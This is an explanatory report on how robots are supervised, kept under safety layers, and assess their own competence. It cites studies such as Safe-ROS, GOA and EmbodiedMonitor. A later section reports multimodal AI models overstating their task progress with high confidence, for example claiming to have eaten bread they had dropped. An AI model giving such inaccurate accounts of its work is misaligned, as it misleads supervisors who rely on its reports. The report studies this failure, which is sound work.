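At first the robot is allowed only to ask. It makes ten requests at blue doors and she refuses one, so it estimates q as 0.1. Asking then takes 4 + 1 = 5 seconds and acting under supervision takes 1 + 2 = 3, so the robot requests permission to try the supervised level at blue doors. At red doors she refuses six requests out of ten. Asking takes 10 seconds there and acting under supervision would take 13, so the robot continues to ask.

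The robot can make the wrong choice if she objects less often when watching than when asked. Suppose it would do something wrong at a green door 40% of the time. When it asks, she has to look at the door, and she refuses 40% of the requests. Asking takes 8 seconds. When she only has to watch, she sometimes looks away and catches half of the mistakes. The robot therefore records overrides on 20% of its attempts, calculates a total of 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5 seconds, and chooses to act while she watches. But if a missed mistake is as bad as an override, the real total is 1 + 0.4 × 20 = 9 seconds, and asking would have been better. If a missed mistake is worse than an override, the robot's choice is worse still.

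The robot in this example has learned how often the person steps in, which is only a rough guide to how often the robot goes wrong. Basich and colleagues acknowledge this. They define a system's competence as the optimal level of autonomy given the person's true pattern of responses, so it depends on the person as well as on the robot's chance of success. A person who underestimates the robot will keep it at a low level of autonomy permanently.

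### What the robot can and can't learn from feedback

Basich and colleagues prove that their robot eventually settles on the best level of autonomy for every situation, but the proof relies on strong conditions. The person must respond consistently, her pattern of responses must stabilize, and the robot must keep encountering every situation repeatedly. The last condition is unlikely to hold for an AUV on its only dive under a particular glacier. Even in the car simulation, which needed fewer than 60 responses, the robot had not learned the best level for about 10% of situations because it met them rarely or never. In the field, rare situations may be the ones where a mistake has the worst consequences.

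The robot also has to recognise which situations are alike. Suppose it can open doors by pushing but not by pulling, and can't tell the two kinds apart. If a person approves only the doors it can push, her answers are consistent but will look random to the robot. It will then probably rely on more help than it needs.

In *CRAFT*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study how broadly a robot should apply a single correction. In their example, a robot puts a glass of water next to a laptop, close to the edge of the table, and hears "Not there." The person may want drinks kept away from the laptop or away from the edge, and once the laptop moves, the two rules lead to different placements. CRAFT reuses the earlier verdict if the new situation is almost identical. Otherwise it combines memory with possible general rules, giving more weight to whichever has better predicted earlier feedback. In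 simulation this worked better than memory of corrections alone, but the system did not adapt reliably when the requirements changed.

For dangerous actions, it is safer to apply permission narrowly, though the robot then has to ask more often. When Basich and colleagues did this with the car, approval to edge out when an oncoming vehicle was far away did not count as approval at any other distance.

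### A safety layer that can overrule the planner

The arrangements described so far depend on a person or software assessing how well the robot is doing. Engineers can also leave the robot's planner unchanged and add a separate program that enforces one simple rule. This program doesn't need information about where the robot is going or why.

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes such a layer, built at the University of Manchester for a small four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. The robot runs on ROS, widely used software for connecting a robot's parts. The layer's rule was that the robot must stop immediately if it detected an obstacle within 5 centimetres.

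The planner sends its speed commands to an intermediate program, which normally passes them on to the wheels. The safety program reads the robot's laser scanner. If anything is closer than 5 centimetres, it signals the intermediate program, which then replaces every command from the planner with a speed of zero.

The safety program has a single plan, so it is far easier to verify than a planner. Benjumea and colleagues proved two statements:

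- Whenever the safety program believes that the robot is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes that the robot has stopped.
- After a request to stop, the intermediate program sends only a speed of zero. Otherwise it passes on the planner's commands unchanged.

They then tested the robot on a tour of three inspection points. In a simulated nuclear waste store, the planner brought the robot too close to walls and objects so often that they had to adjust the planner's settings. The safety program still had to step in several times after that. In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected something within the limit.

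These results are good evidence that the layer catches a planner's mistakes, but the proofs have limits. The safety program records the belief that the robot has stopped as soon as it sends the signal, without measuring whether the wheels are still turning. "Eventually" also sets no deadline, because the verification tool could not handle explicit times. A robot moving at half a metre per second covers 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so even a short delay could cause a collision. The second proof covers a model of the intermediate program, not the code that ran on the robot.

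The layer also should have been more independent of the planner. The two shared a computer and a laser scanner, so if the scanner broke, both could have lost the data they needed to detect obstacles. Benjumea and colleagues want a final version to have separate processors and redundant sensors.

They also point out that the robot may stop near a hazard. During a stop, the intermediate program blocks every movement, including one that would take the robot away from the obstacle, so a complete system needs a way to recover. The same design could instead enforce a speed limit, which would still let the robot move.

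A layer like this suits dangers that engineers can express as a simple rule about something the robot measures well, such as its distance to a wall. It would have done little for Waymo's cars. "Do not enter a closed road" is a simple rule, but the cars had failed to recognise that the roads were closed.

### What the restrictions cost

Slowing a robot down can increase the total risk, because the robot spends longer in a dangerous place. In an invented example, a search robot needs 2 hours in a damaged building at full speed and has a 3% chance of a serious collision. At half speed it needs 4 hours and has a 1% chance. If falling debris has a 1.5% chance of destroying the robot in any hour, the total risk is about 3 + 3 = 6% at full speed and 1 + 6 = 7% at half speed. Half speed would be safer only if the debris risk were below 1% an hour, because the two extra hours would then add less than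 the 2 percentage points saved on collisions.

The same reasoning applies to radiation, which damages electronics over time, and to batteries. An assessor therefore can't use the break-even rule with a single probability of failure for a cautious robot. She has to separate the failures that caution prevents from those that become more likely with time.

Teleoperation can require more people than doing the same work manually. The Idaho survey took six people, while the manual method took three. The robot's own camera did not show obstacles around the wheels, so workers had to set up extra cameras on cables inside the building, and the robot could move only very slowly. Compared with sending people in to do the survey, using the robot still cut the workers' total radiation dose from 82 to 7 millirem and the survey time from 3 months to 3 days. Workers received part of the remaining dose while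 helping the robot, for example up and down a flight of stairs.

People who do the robot's work also get tired. After the attack on the World Trade Center in 2001, sleep-deprived operators made mistakes as they steered robots through the rubble, where dust and poor light obscured the view. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, plant workers with brief training controlled robots for many hours in protective suits, sometimes with radiation alarms sounding. Chiou and colleagues reported in 2019 that those robots had some autonomous abilities, but the operators used pure teleoperation because they did not trust them. Distrust may have been reasonable for an untested robot in a wrecked reactor building, but it left exhausted people to do the driving. An assessor should therefore compare the robot with an operator who is as tired as the real one will be eight hours into a shift.

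Each handover adds its own risk. The person may not know what the robot was doing, or may be busy with something else. Chiou's switcher sometimes took over while a participant was manoeuvring through a narrow gap, which could have caused a collision. The group suggests that the software should explain the reason for a switch, and that either the operator or the software should be able to delay it briefly, for instance until a manoeuvre is finished. A handover at a place the team has chosen in advance, such as the entrance to a room, should be easier still, because the operator can look at the map and camera before the robot arrives.

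## How can a robot assess its own competence?

A supervisor has less to watch for if the robot warns her when it predicts that it will fail. In CSIRO's tunnel experiment, most people preferred being asked for help to spotting the trouble themselves. To ask at the right moment, a robot needs a self-assessment, an estimate of its own competence.

Researchers have tried three main ways for a robot to assess its own competence. It can simulate the task before it starts, watch for surprises while it works, or check whether the assumptions behind its software still hold.

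### Factorized Machine Self-Confidence

A robot may fail because the task is too hard, but also because its map is wrong or its planner ran out of time. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, propose a separate score for each possible weakness. Their framework, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, has five factors:

- **Task interpretation:** does the robot's goal match what the user wants?
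- **Model quality:** does the robot's model of the world match reality?
- **Solver quality:** how close does the robot's planner come to the best plan, or to one from a trusted planner?
- **Outcome assessment:** if the robot follows its plan, how likely are results the user would accept?
- **Past experience:** how did the robot do on similar tasks?

One example is a delivery vehicle that has to cross a road network without being caught by a pursuer. On its first trip, it may score high on task interpretation and low on past experience. If engineers then give it a more detailed model of the roads, model quality goes up, but solver quality may go down unless the computer also gets more time to plan. A single overall score could hide these differences.

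Israelsen and colleagues work out only outcome assessment and solver quality in detail. They find it harder to turn the user's intentions or the robot's past into a calculation.

Outcome assessment needs more than the average result, which is what planners usually try to improve. Suppose a robot has 60 seconds to reach a door. One route always takes 50 seconds, and another takes 20 or 80 seconds with equal probability. Both average 50 seconds, but the robot will be late half the time on the second route.

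### Simulating the task before it starts

Generalized Outcome Assessment, or GOA, uses all the simulated results. The robot runs the task several times in its world model, which is a simulation of itself and its surroundings that includes chance events. It then compares the results with a threshold set by the user. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* gives this formula:

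ratio = Σ (z_j − z* + 1) P(z_j) / Σ (z* − z_m) P(z_m)

GOA = 1 / (1 + e^(−ratio))

- **z** is an outcome, scaled so that higher is better, and **z*** is the user's threshold.
- **P(z)** is the share of simulated runs with that outcome.
- The upper sum covers outcomes that meet the threshold, and the lower sum covers those that fall short.

The extra 1 in the upper sum gives some credit to a run that only just meets the threshold.

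Suppose five simulated runs take 45, 50, 55, 62 and 70 seconds, and the limit is 60. Shorter times are better, so z is the negative of the time.

| Time | Seconds within or over the limit | Added to upper sum | Added to lower sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 s | 15 within | 16 × 0.2 = 3.2 | – |
| 50 s | 10 within | 11 × 0.2 = 2.2 | – |
| 55 s | 5 within | 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 | – |
| 62 s | 2 over | – | 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 |
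| 70 s | 10 over | – | 10 × 0.2 = 2.0 |
| Total | | 6.6 | 2.4 |

The ratio is 6.6/2.4 = 2.75, and the printed formula gives a GOA of 0.94. But the formula has a mistake. Neither sum can be negative, so the GOA can never be less than 0.5, even for a robot that is late in every simulation. Yet the paper gives the range of GOA as 0 to 1, and its experiments include values close to 0.

The paper also describes the ratio as ranging from minus infinity to plus infinity, which is true only of its logarithm. If the logarithm replaces the ratio in the second line, the formula simplifies to

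GOA = upper sum / (upper sum + lower sum) = 6.6 / 9.0 = 0.73.

The later paper *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) supports this reading. It divides the difference between the two sums by their total, which gives a score from −1 to 1. Rescaling that score to run from 0 to 1 gives the same 0.73.

The robot can turn the number into words for the supervisor. It reports "very bad" confidence below 0.25, "bad" up to 0.4, "fair" up to 0.6, "good" up to 0.75 and "very good" above that. The robot in the example would report "good" confidence.

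### Why the score is not a probability

Three of the five simulated runs met the limit, so the estimated probability of success is 0.6, while GOA is 0.73. The two can differ much more because GOA also counts how early or late each run is. If the slowest run took 120 seconds instead of 70, GOA would fall to 6.6/19.0 = 0.35, or "bad", although three of the five runs would still be on time. A robot that takes 10 seconds half the time and 70 seconds the other half scores 51/61 = 0.84, so it would report very good confidence in a task it fails half the time.

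This weighting makes sense if being very late is much worse than being slightly late. But an assessor can't use the score in the break-even rule. For that, she would need the robot to report the share of simulated runs that failed.

The share of simulated runs that succeed is also uncertain when there are few runs. The ground robot in the 2024 experiments used ten simulations for each assessment. If its true chance of failure were 5%, all ten would succeed about 60% of the time (0.95^10 = 0.60).

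A user can ask about a robot's confidence in several outcomes of one mission. Conlon and colleagues simulated an aircraft with a 2.6-metre wingspan that had 60 seconds to visit up to six targets. Using GOA, the aircraft could estimate from 25 simulated flights its confidence in finishing with enough battery, reaching its first target in time and visiting enough targets. When they tested it in calm air and in a steady wind, GOA could detect changes in what the aircraft was able to achieve. An operator could therefore learn that the aircraft can visit two targets in the wind but not five, and change the mission instead of cancelling it.

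### Measuring surprise

A simulation run before the mission cannot include debris that falls later, but during the mission the robot can compare each observation with what its model predicted.

The surprise index is the total probability of all events less likely than the one the robot observed. A low value means a big surprise. Suppose the search robot's model makes these predictions about how far it will move in the next second:

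| Distance moved | Predicted probability | Surprise index if this happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.25 m | 0.08 | 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07 |
| 0.5 m | 0.60 | 0.02 + 0.08 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.40 |
| 0.75 m | 0.25 | 0.02 + 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.15 |
| 1 m | 0.05 | 0.02 |

If the robot moves 0.25 metres, only two outcomes were less likely, so the index is 0.07. If it doesn't move at all, no outcome was less likely, so the index is 0. The most likely distance scores 0.40 in this small example, but the most likely value of a smooth distribution such as the bell curve scores 1.

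The robot can calculate the index for several quantities, such as its position in each direction, and use the lowest value as its score for model quality, the second factor in the list above.

A surprise shows that the model was wrong about something, but not whether the task is at risk. For example, traveling faster than expected also counts as a surprise. To find out how the surprise affects the task, the robot has to run the simulation again.

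### Reassessing only after a surprise

Simulations take time, so Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, let surprise decide when to repeat them. They call the method Event-Triggered Generalized Outcome Assessment. It works like this:

1. Before the task, the robot simulates it and stores a prediction for every moment.
2. It calculates its GOA from the simulations and reports this to the supervisor.
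3. During the task, it observes its state, for example once a second.
4. It compares the observation with the stored prediction and takes the lowest surprise index among the quantities it monitors.
5. If that value is above a threshold, it carries on.
6. If the value is below the threshold, it simulates the rest of the task from where it is now, using what it has learned about its surroundings. It stores the new predictions and reports a new GOA.

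One study tested event-triggered reassessment on a simulated delivery robot in a grid of 50 by 50 squares. The robot could choose among three destinations. Craters damaged it, and dust made its movements less predictable. In one condition, the craters and dust moved after ten steps without the robot's knowledge. The robot made 100 delivery attempts with each of three methods: event-triggered reassessment, a single assessment at the start, and a random choice of destination. When the craters and dust moved, it made significantly more deliveries with event-triggered reassessment than with either of the other methods. When nothing moved, reassessing made no difference, and both kinds of assessment beat random choice.

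In a second test, the researchers added obstacles during the task and later removed them, or did the reverse. The robot's confidence fell when the task became harder and rose when it became easier. The rise is useful too, because it can show a supervisor that the robot no longer needs such close control.

### Sandbags and a cardboard box

*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* tested the method on a real wheeled robot in a 4-by-10-metre laboratory area. The researchers made the ground uneven with sandbags or blocked the path with a large box. Over 20 runs in each condition, the robot's model-quality score was significantly lower when it met sandbags or a box that its model did not include than when its model already included the sandbags. The same pattern had appeared in simulation.

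The researchers then tried seven thresholds in a simulated drive. The robot met two unexpected obstacles, a rough patch after about 20 seconds and a wall after about 40. If it had reassessed at every step, its confidence would have dropped at the rough patch and fallen almost to zero at the wall. With a low threshold, it rarely reassessed and its confidence was often outdated, while a high threshold made it follow the changes closely but spend far more time on simulations.

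In the paper, a surprise check took 0.003 seconds on average, and a reassessment took 46 seconds. The task limited driving to 60 seconds, but the researchers did not count assessment time towards that limit. In a collapsing building, 46 seconds could be too long to wait for a new estimate.

Even a perfect model causes some unnecessary reassessments. If the predictions follow a smooth distribution and are exactly right, the surprise index still falls below 0.05 on 5% of checks. A robot that monitors three independent quantities would reassess on about 14% of checks (1 − 0.95³). The researchers suggest a high threshold for a Mars rover, which should catch problems early, and a low one for a food delivery robot, which should not keep stopping. But a rover like Perseverance has a slow computer, which makes frequent simulation harder.

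The threshold test measured accuracy as agreement with a GOA recalculated at every step, not with how often the robot succeeded. If the world model was wrong in a way the robot never noticed, the GOA being tested and the one it was compared with would be wrong together.

In a final demonstration, the paper's first author supervised ten runs. Each time, someone placed a box in front of the robot, and it stopped. It soon fell well behind its predicted position, which triggered a reassessment. The robot reported very bad confidence, and the supervisor teleoperated it around the box. After he handed back control, the robot reported very good confidence and reached its goal by itself.

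This shows that the parts work together, but the case was easy. The robot could not steer around obstacles, so any box in its path would make it fail, and it identified the obstacle from printed markers on the box. A supervisor with a video feed could also have seen the box.

What each robot monitored affected when its warning came. This robot monitored only its position, so the warning came only after the box had stopped it. The simulated delivery robot monitored the number of craters and dust zones in view, so it could change its destination before reaching them. Neither robot would have reacted to rising radiation, because neither monitored it.

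### Checking the assumptions behind the software

Simulation and surprise both require a model that can predict what the robot will experience. In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Gautam and colleagues start instead from the assumptions engineers made when they wrote the robot's software. If the software assumes that the camera is clear and the wheels drive straight, the robot can check both assumptions continuously.

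The engineers first list the assumptions and, for as many as they can, write a small program called an alignment checker that tests whether the assumption holds. For a simulated robot driving to a charger, they assumed, among other things, that camera images were up to date, that nothing else moved, and that the robot drove at the expected speed. The engineers also write a few progress checkers, which measure things like average speed or the share of the distance covered. These can reveal problems that the listed assumptions don't cover.

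The robot then estimates its chance of finishing in time:

1. It combines the latest results from all the checkers into a list of numbers. It smooths the alignment results so that one bad reading has less effect.
2. It searches its records of earlier runs for the moments with the most similar lists.
3. For each of these moments, it looks up how much longer the rest of the run took than the planner had expected. If the planner expected 50 seconds and the robot needed 90, the factor is 90/50 = 1.8.
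4. It applies each factor to the current plan: predicted total time = time so far + planned remaining time × factor.
5. It adds up the weights of the earlier moments that predict success. More similar moments have more weight.

In an invented example, a robot has a limit of 220 seconds. It has been driving for 60, and its planner expects 80 more. It finds three similar moments:

| Factor | Weight | Predicted total time | In time? |
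|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 60 + 80 × 1.2 = 156 s | Yes |
| 1.8 | 0.3 | 60 + 80 × 1.8 = 204 s | Yes |
| 2.5 | 0.2 | 60 + 80 × 2.5 = 260 s | No |

The estimated probability of success is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Unlike GOA, this estimate is meant as a probability, so an assessor could use it in the break-even rule if it proved well calibrated.

### Mazes and coloured blocks

Cao and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In the first, the simulated robot drove to its charger while they added camera noise or made its wheels pull to one side. It learned from 82 runs in two mazes, and they tested it on 82 runs in two others. In the second, another simulated robot crossed a grid maze with wrong beliefs about its surroundings. It learned from cases with at most one wrong belief and faced two at once in the test. In the third, a real robot arm called Sawyer had 300 seconds to arrange nine coloured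 blocks on a table. It had 30 training runs and 30 test runs, and the researchers altered the camera's settings in 20 of each.

The charger task tended to take longer to complete when more assumptions were violated. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.89 in each of the four mazes (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship).

The researchers measured how well each robot's estimates separated runs that would succeed from runs that would fail. Their measure is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. All three robots separated the runs well by halfway through the allowed time. The charger robot and the arm reached that point much earlier because their cameras showed the whole scene from above. The robot in the grid maze could sense only the squares next to it, so it had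 to move around to find out which of its beliefs were wrong. A robot in a flooded tunnel or under ice has a similar limit.

Alignment checkers were better than progress-based estimates early in a run and reacted faster to sudden changes. When camera noise began after 60 seconds, the estimate based on alignment checkers fell at once, while the progress-based estimate stayed high for a long time because the robot had been doing well before the noise began.

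But the progress checkers detected a problem that the alignment checkers missed. For the first minute of one trial, a person moved each block just as the arm reached for it. The checker meant to detect moving blocks did not work properly, and the training runs had included nothing like this. The estimate based on alignment alone kept predicting success, while the progress checkers detected the lack of progress and predicted failure within 30 to 40 seconds.

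### When past failures are too mild

The charger robot made its most worrying mistake when its wheels were badly damaged partway through a run and it began to drive in circles. It detected that its assumptions no longer held, but kept predicting that it would finish in time. It had been trained on wheels that pulled to one side, but never this strongly, so the most similar moments in its records came from runs with milder faults. The method always finds a nearest match, even if none is close.

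Cao and colleagues suggest that future versions check whether conditions are within the robot's experience. For example, a robot could withhold a probability when current conditions differ too much from the nearest match in its experience.

The method also takes a lot of work. The software that drove the robot to its charger had about 1,100 lines of code, and the self-assessment needed more than 2,700. In this task, using only the checkers for the sensors gave nearly the same accuracy with much less effort. Even so, someone has to understand the assumptions built into the robot's software, which is difficult if the team bought parts of it from other companies.

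A robot can separate successes from failures and still give misleading probabilities, like the experts who ranked the Explorer's repairs well but expected too many to fail. In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich train a second model to correct the estimates of the robot's original model. On a simulated navigation task and a task with the Sawyer arm, the second model corrected the probabilities as well as standard methods did, and it separated successes from failures very well even when the original model did so poorly.

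### Asking a person about an unfamiliar place

A robot in a new environment can report that it has no basis for estimating its competence. *Robotic self-assessment of competence* (Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx, 2020) describes a robot that then asks a person whether it is competent there.

A neural network turns each camera image into a list of numbers, so that similar places have similar lists. The robot finds the remembered place closest to the current one and calculates

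P(known) = exp(−distance² / S²).

The researchers used a large collection of photographs of places to choose S so that, on average, a photograph and its nearest neighbour in the collection, such as a park and a forest, get a P(known) of 0.5. If the current place is half the typical distance between nearest neighbours from a remembered one, P(known) is 0.84. At twice the typical distance, it is 0.06.

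When P(known) is below a set threshold, the robot asks for help and stores the answer with the image. Above the threshold, it reuses the answer it got for the most similar place.

Burghouts and colleagues demonstrated how a robot can learn where it is competent by asking a person. They used images recorded by a robot in an office building, and the task was to find people. The robot started in a corridor and asked whether it was competent there. The person said yes, because people in the corridor stood upright in plain view. The robot applied this answer to other corridors without asking again. At a laboratory it asked once more, and the person said it was not competent there, because desks and chairs hid people who were sitting down. On a second trip along the same route, the robot needed no answers. The demonstration covered only one building, and they gave no figures for how often the robot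 judged its competence correctly.

The person can also give the robot general rules in advance, such as "not competent in nature". The robot then combines how a place looks with how closely the words are related. A park looks somewhat like a forest, and the word "forest" is closely related to "nature", so the robot would have some doubt about its competence in a park.

In a field mission, the person's answer is the least reliable part of the method. Anyone in the office could see whether the robot was finding people, but in an unexplored cave the supervisor may know as little about the robot's chances as the robot does. The method also treats places that look alike as equally difficult, so deceptive ground like Summerland Trail could make its estimates wrong too.

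### Failure detectors for learned policies

Many newer robots use a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images directly into movements. Engineers usually train the network on human demonstrations. It has no written list of assumptions to check, and it may have no world model for simulating the results of the robot's actions.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a failure detector for such policies that learns only from successful runs. This helps because engineers can't collect examples of every way a robot might fail, and some failures would destroy the robot.

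The detector first reduces the policy's observations and actions at each moment to a single score. One version uses a second neural network that has learned what successful runs look like, and the score rises when the current situation is unlike them. The detector then sets a limit for the score using conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past scores to give the limit a known rate of false alarms.

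In a simplified example, engineers record the highest score from each of 19 successful runs that they did not use for training, and set the limit at the largest of these scores. If the next run is also successful and takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20. It will therefore exceed the limit 1 time in 20, a false alarm rate of 5%. FAIL-Detect refines this by varying the limit during the task, because a robot's score may normally be higher while it grasps an object than while it moves through empty space.

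In the researchers' tests on handling tasks, FAIL-Detect found failures more accurately and sooner than earlier detectors. However, the statistical guarantee covers only false alarms. If a robot drops a cup in a scene that looks just like its successful runs, its score may never exceed the limit. The guarantee also holds only if the new conditions match those of the recorded runs. In an unfamiliar building, the score may stay above the limit throughout a successful run.

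*SAFE*, by Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), estimates how likely a robot is to fail from signals inside its policy's neural network. It is designed for general-purpose policies that follow spoken or written instructions. It has to be trained on both successful and failed runs, but the failures can come from other tasks. The researchers tested it in simulation and on real robots, using tasks that were not in its training data.

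Both detectors were developed for robots that handle objects. In that work, the robot can often stop and wait for help after an alarm.

### What could Autosub3 have known about the ridge?

Suppose Autosub3 had carried each kind of self-assessment when it came upon the unexpected ridge under Pine Island Glacier.

A simulation before the dive would have used the flat seabed that NOC expected, so the resulting confidence estimate would have been too high, however many runs the simulation included. A surprise check could have detected the ridge once the sonar measured a much shallower seabed than the model predicted. The vehicle could then have simulated the rest of the mission again using the part of the ridge it had already measured, but it would still have had to guess the shape of the seabed beyond that part.

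The team knew it was assuming a flat seabed, so an alignment checker for that assumption would have been easy to write. Working out how the violation affected the mission would have been harder, because the method needs earlier runs in which the same assumption failed, and hardly any AUV had yet been under an ice shelf. A failure detector trained on successful runs would also have lacked runs from under the ice. The team had plenty of successful runs in open water, but nearly everything under the ice would have looked unusual compared with them.

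The vehicle could have recognised that the place was unfamiliar, but it could not ask anyone for help. An AUV under ice has to act on its self-assessment alone, much as the simulated delivery robot changed its own destination. It could turn back when its confidence fell below a limit the assessor set before the dive. Too strict a limit would have brought Autosub3 back at the first sign of the ridge, before it had mapped the feature Jenkins most wanted to study.

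## Can a robot's report about itself be trusted?

Autosub3 would have had to act on its self-assessment alone, but many field robots can send theirs to a supervisor. It then matters both whether the report is accurate and whether it helps her make better decisions. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* likewise treats the robot's assessment, its communication and the person's understanding of it as separate stages to measure. An accurate report doesn't help if the supervisor ignores it, and the more she relies on an inaccurate one, the more harm it does.

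### Eight models report on their own work

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models keep track of their own progress. Eight multimodal models, which take in images as well as text, each controlled a simulated body in indoor scenes such as kitchens and offices. They all attempted the same 100 tasks. The simplest were single movements such as waving, and the hardest had several parts, such as finding and eating bread and then lying down.

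At each step the model received a first-person picture, a list of the objects in view and a record of its actions so far. It reported which parts of the task were complete and whether its last action had changed anything, and predicted which parts would be complete at the end. It gave a confidence for each answer.

The researchers also deliberately disturbed some tasks by keeping a door from opening, ending a walk early, or making a held object fall. The simulator sent no error message, so the model had to detect the problem from the next picture and list. There was about one disturbance per run on average, and 49.1% of the 800 runs had none.

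Late in a task, all eight models overstated their progress, by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. Yang and colleagues suggest that progress is easier to judge early on, when the right answer is usually "nothing done yet". Later, the model has to check whether its latest action worked and whether its earlier results still hold.

Forecasts of the final result improved as the work went on. The models first forecast almost complete success, then lowered their forecasts as evidence came in. Even after the task had ended, they overestimated how much of it they had completed.

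### Eating the wrong vegetable

The models were fairly good at recognising real progress, but worse at recognising when nothing had changed or when they had lost something they had already achieved.

One model that was supposed to wash its face and then eat bread picked up an aubergine, ate it, and reported progress with 96% confidence. Acting on the wrong object accounted for 71% of one model's false reports of progress and 67% of another's. These percentages are less certain than the errors themselves, because the researchers had one of the eight models classify the errors.

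In another run, a disturbance made the body drop its bread. The model inferred from its empty hand that it had eaten the bread and reported progress with 88% confidence, although the bread was in plain view on the floor and the body's hunger level had not changed. A different model picked up a mop, correctly reported progress, and then lost the mop to a disturbance. It detected that the mopping had failed but reported that nothing had changed. It gave 99% confidence for both the correct report and the wrong one. A sampling robot with this weakness could drop its swab on the way back and still report that it had a sample.

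Such mistakes also affect the forecasts. When a model revised its forecast while falsely reporting progress, its forecast of how much of the task it would complete rose by 30.6 percentage points on average, while forecast accuracy fell by 27.3.

The eight models were mainly lighter ones, and they worked in tidy simulated rooms, so the results don't cover the strongest models or any robot in dust and rubble. In two of the model families, the nominally weaker model did better at both the tasks and the judgements about them, so a more capable model may not report better.

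### A written description of the robot

The model that dropped its bread guessed at a result it should have checked. In *iAm.md*, Guarino, Musumeci and colleagues (2026) try to prevent such unsupported guesses by giving an AI agent a written description of the robot it controls. A program generates this text file once for each robot. The file covers the robot's joints, sensors and software functions, and lists what remains unknown.

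The study used a simulated one-armed robot called TIAGo. According to the robot's file, a successful gripper command shows only that the gripper moved as ordered. The file marks as unknown whether the gripper is still holding the object, because the robot has no sensor that could confirm it. Before acting, the agent checks the request against the file, the objects it has observed and the robot's working software. If it lacks the evidence to go ahead, it reports that it is blocked.

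The researchers asked the agent to write a program to make the robot pick up a drink can and put it on a sofa. With the file, the agent had a working program after 50 minutes, and 4 of its 10 attempts to grasp the can succeeded. Without the file, it failed all 19 attempts and ran out of time after 110 minutes.

If the attempts were independent, chance would produce a gap like this less than 1% of the time. But the attempts came from one run with the file and one without it, and an agent that starts badly may repeat the same mistake 19 times. The test also measured whether the robot could do the task, not how often the agent judged the robot's abilities correctly. To measure that, the researchers would also have to give the agent tasks the robot can't do and count how often it refuses.

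### Calibration and ranking

A report that gives a confidence can be wrong in degree as well as in content. Yang and colleagues measured this with expected calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. In an invented example, a robot reports 100 times that it has completed a task:

| Stated confidence | Reports | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
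| 95% | 60 | 54 | 90% | 5 points |
| 85% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 20 points |

Weighting each group by its size gives an expected calibration error of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 11 percentage points. Yang and colleagues calculated this error using ten bands of confidence. When the models judged after a task which parts they had completed, their calibration errors ranged from 9.2% to 35.4%. They were generally overconfident, even though they had the final picture and the full record of their actions.

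The robot in the example is overconfident in both rows, but its confidence still helps to rank its reports, because its 95% reports are more reliable than its 85% reports. Yang and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the same score used to measure how well the charger robot's estimates separated successes from failures. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen correct report has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Guessing scores 50%, and the robot in the example scores 69%.

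When the researchers pooled reports from all runs, the eight models scored between 53% and 93%, depending on the model and the type of report. Pooled scores can make a model look better than it is, because it may only be telling easy tasks from hard ones. A supervisor following one mission needs to know which reports within that mission to doubt. Within single runs, the model with the lowest pooled score did no better than chance at judging whether its last action had changed anything.

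Overconfidence is fairly easy to correct if there are enough past reports to compare with the facts. In the example, the supervisor could read 95% as 90% and 85% as 65%. Yang and colleagues fitted a curve for each model and type of report:

new confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × L + b)), where L = ln(old confidence / (1 − old confidence))

With a = 1.30 and b = −1.64, this curve makes almost exactly the two corrections in the example. The researchers fitted a and b on some tasks and tested the curve on others. It reduced the calibration error for every model and every type of report. For judgements made after the task, the largest error fell from 35.4% to 13.9%, while the smallest hardly changed.

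But the curve never moves a less confident report above a more confident one, so it can't improve the ranking. For the model that ranked its single steps no better than chance, the calibration error fell from 20.4% to 0.03% because the curve gave all its reports nearly the same confidence, close to the share that were correct. Similarly, the robot in the example could state 80% every time and be perfectly calibrated, but its supervisor couldn't tell which reports to check. Improving the ranking takes more information about each case, as in the second model that Cao and colleagues trained to correct a robot's estimates.

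### Checking only the doubtful reports

Suppose the supervisor in the example checks only the 85% reports, and each check reveals the truth. She makes 40 checks instead of 100 and finds 14 of the 20 failures. If she had picked 40 reports at random, she would have found about 8.

She misses 6 failures. If a check takes 2 minutes, she saves 60 × 2 = 120 minutes, or 20 minutes per missed failure. Checking only the doubtful reports is therefore worthwhile if an unnoticed failure wastes less than 20 minutes on average. If it wastes more, she should check every report.

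She needs calibrated numbers to tell from the reports whether a check is worth making. Suppose an unnoticed failure loses her 30 minutes and a check takes 2. If a 95% report had a 5% chance of being wrong, skipping the check would lose her 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 minutes on average, so she would skip it. But these reports are wrong 10% of the time, so skipping the check loses her 3 minutes on average, and she should make it. The robot's overconfidence would lead her to skip 60 checks that were worth making.

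Yang and colleagues recommend using recalibrated confidence to decide when to check again or call a person. They advise against showing operators the raw numbers because this could lead them to trust the robot too much.

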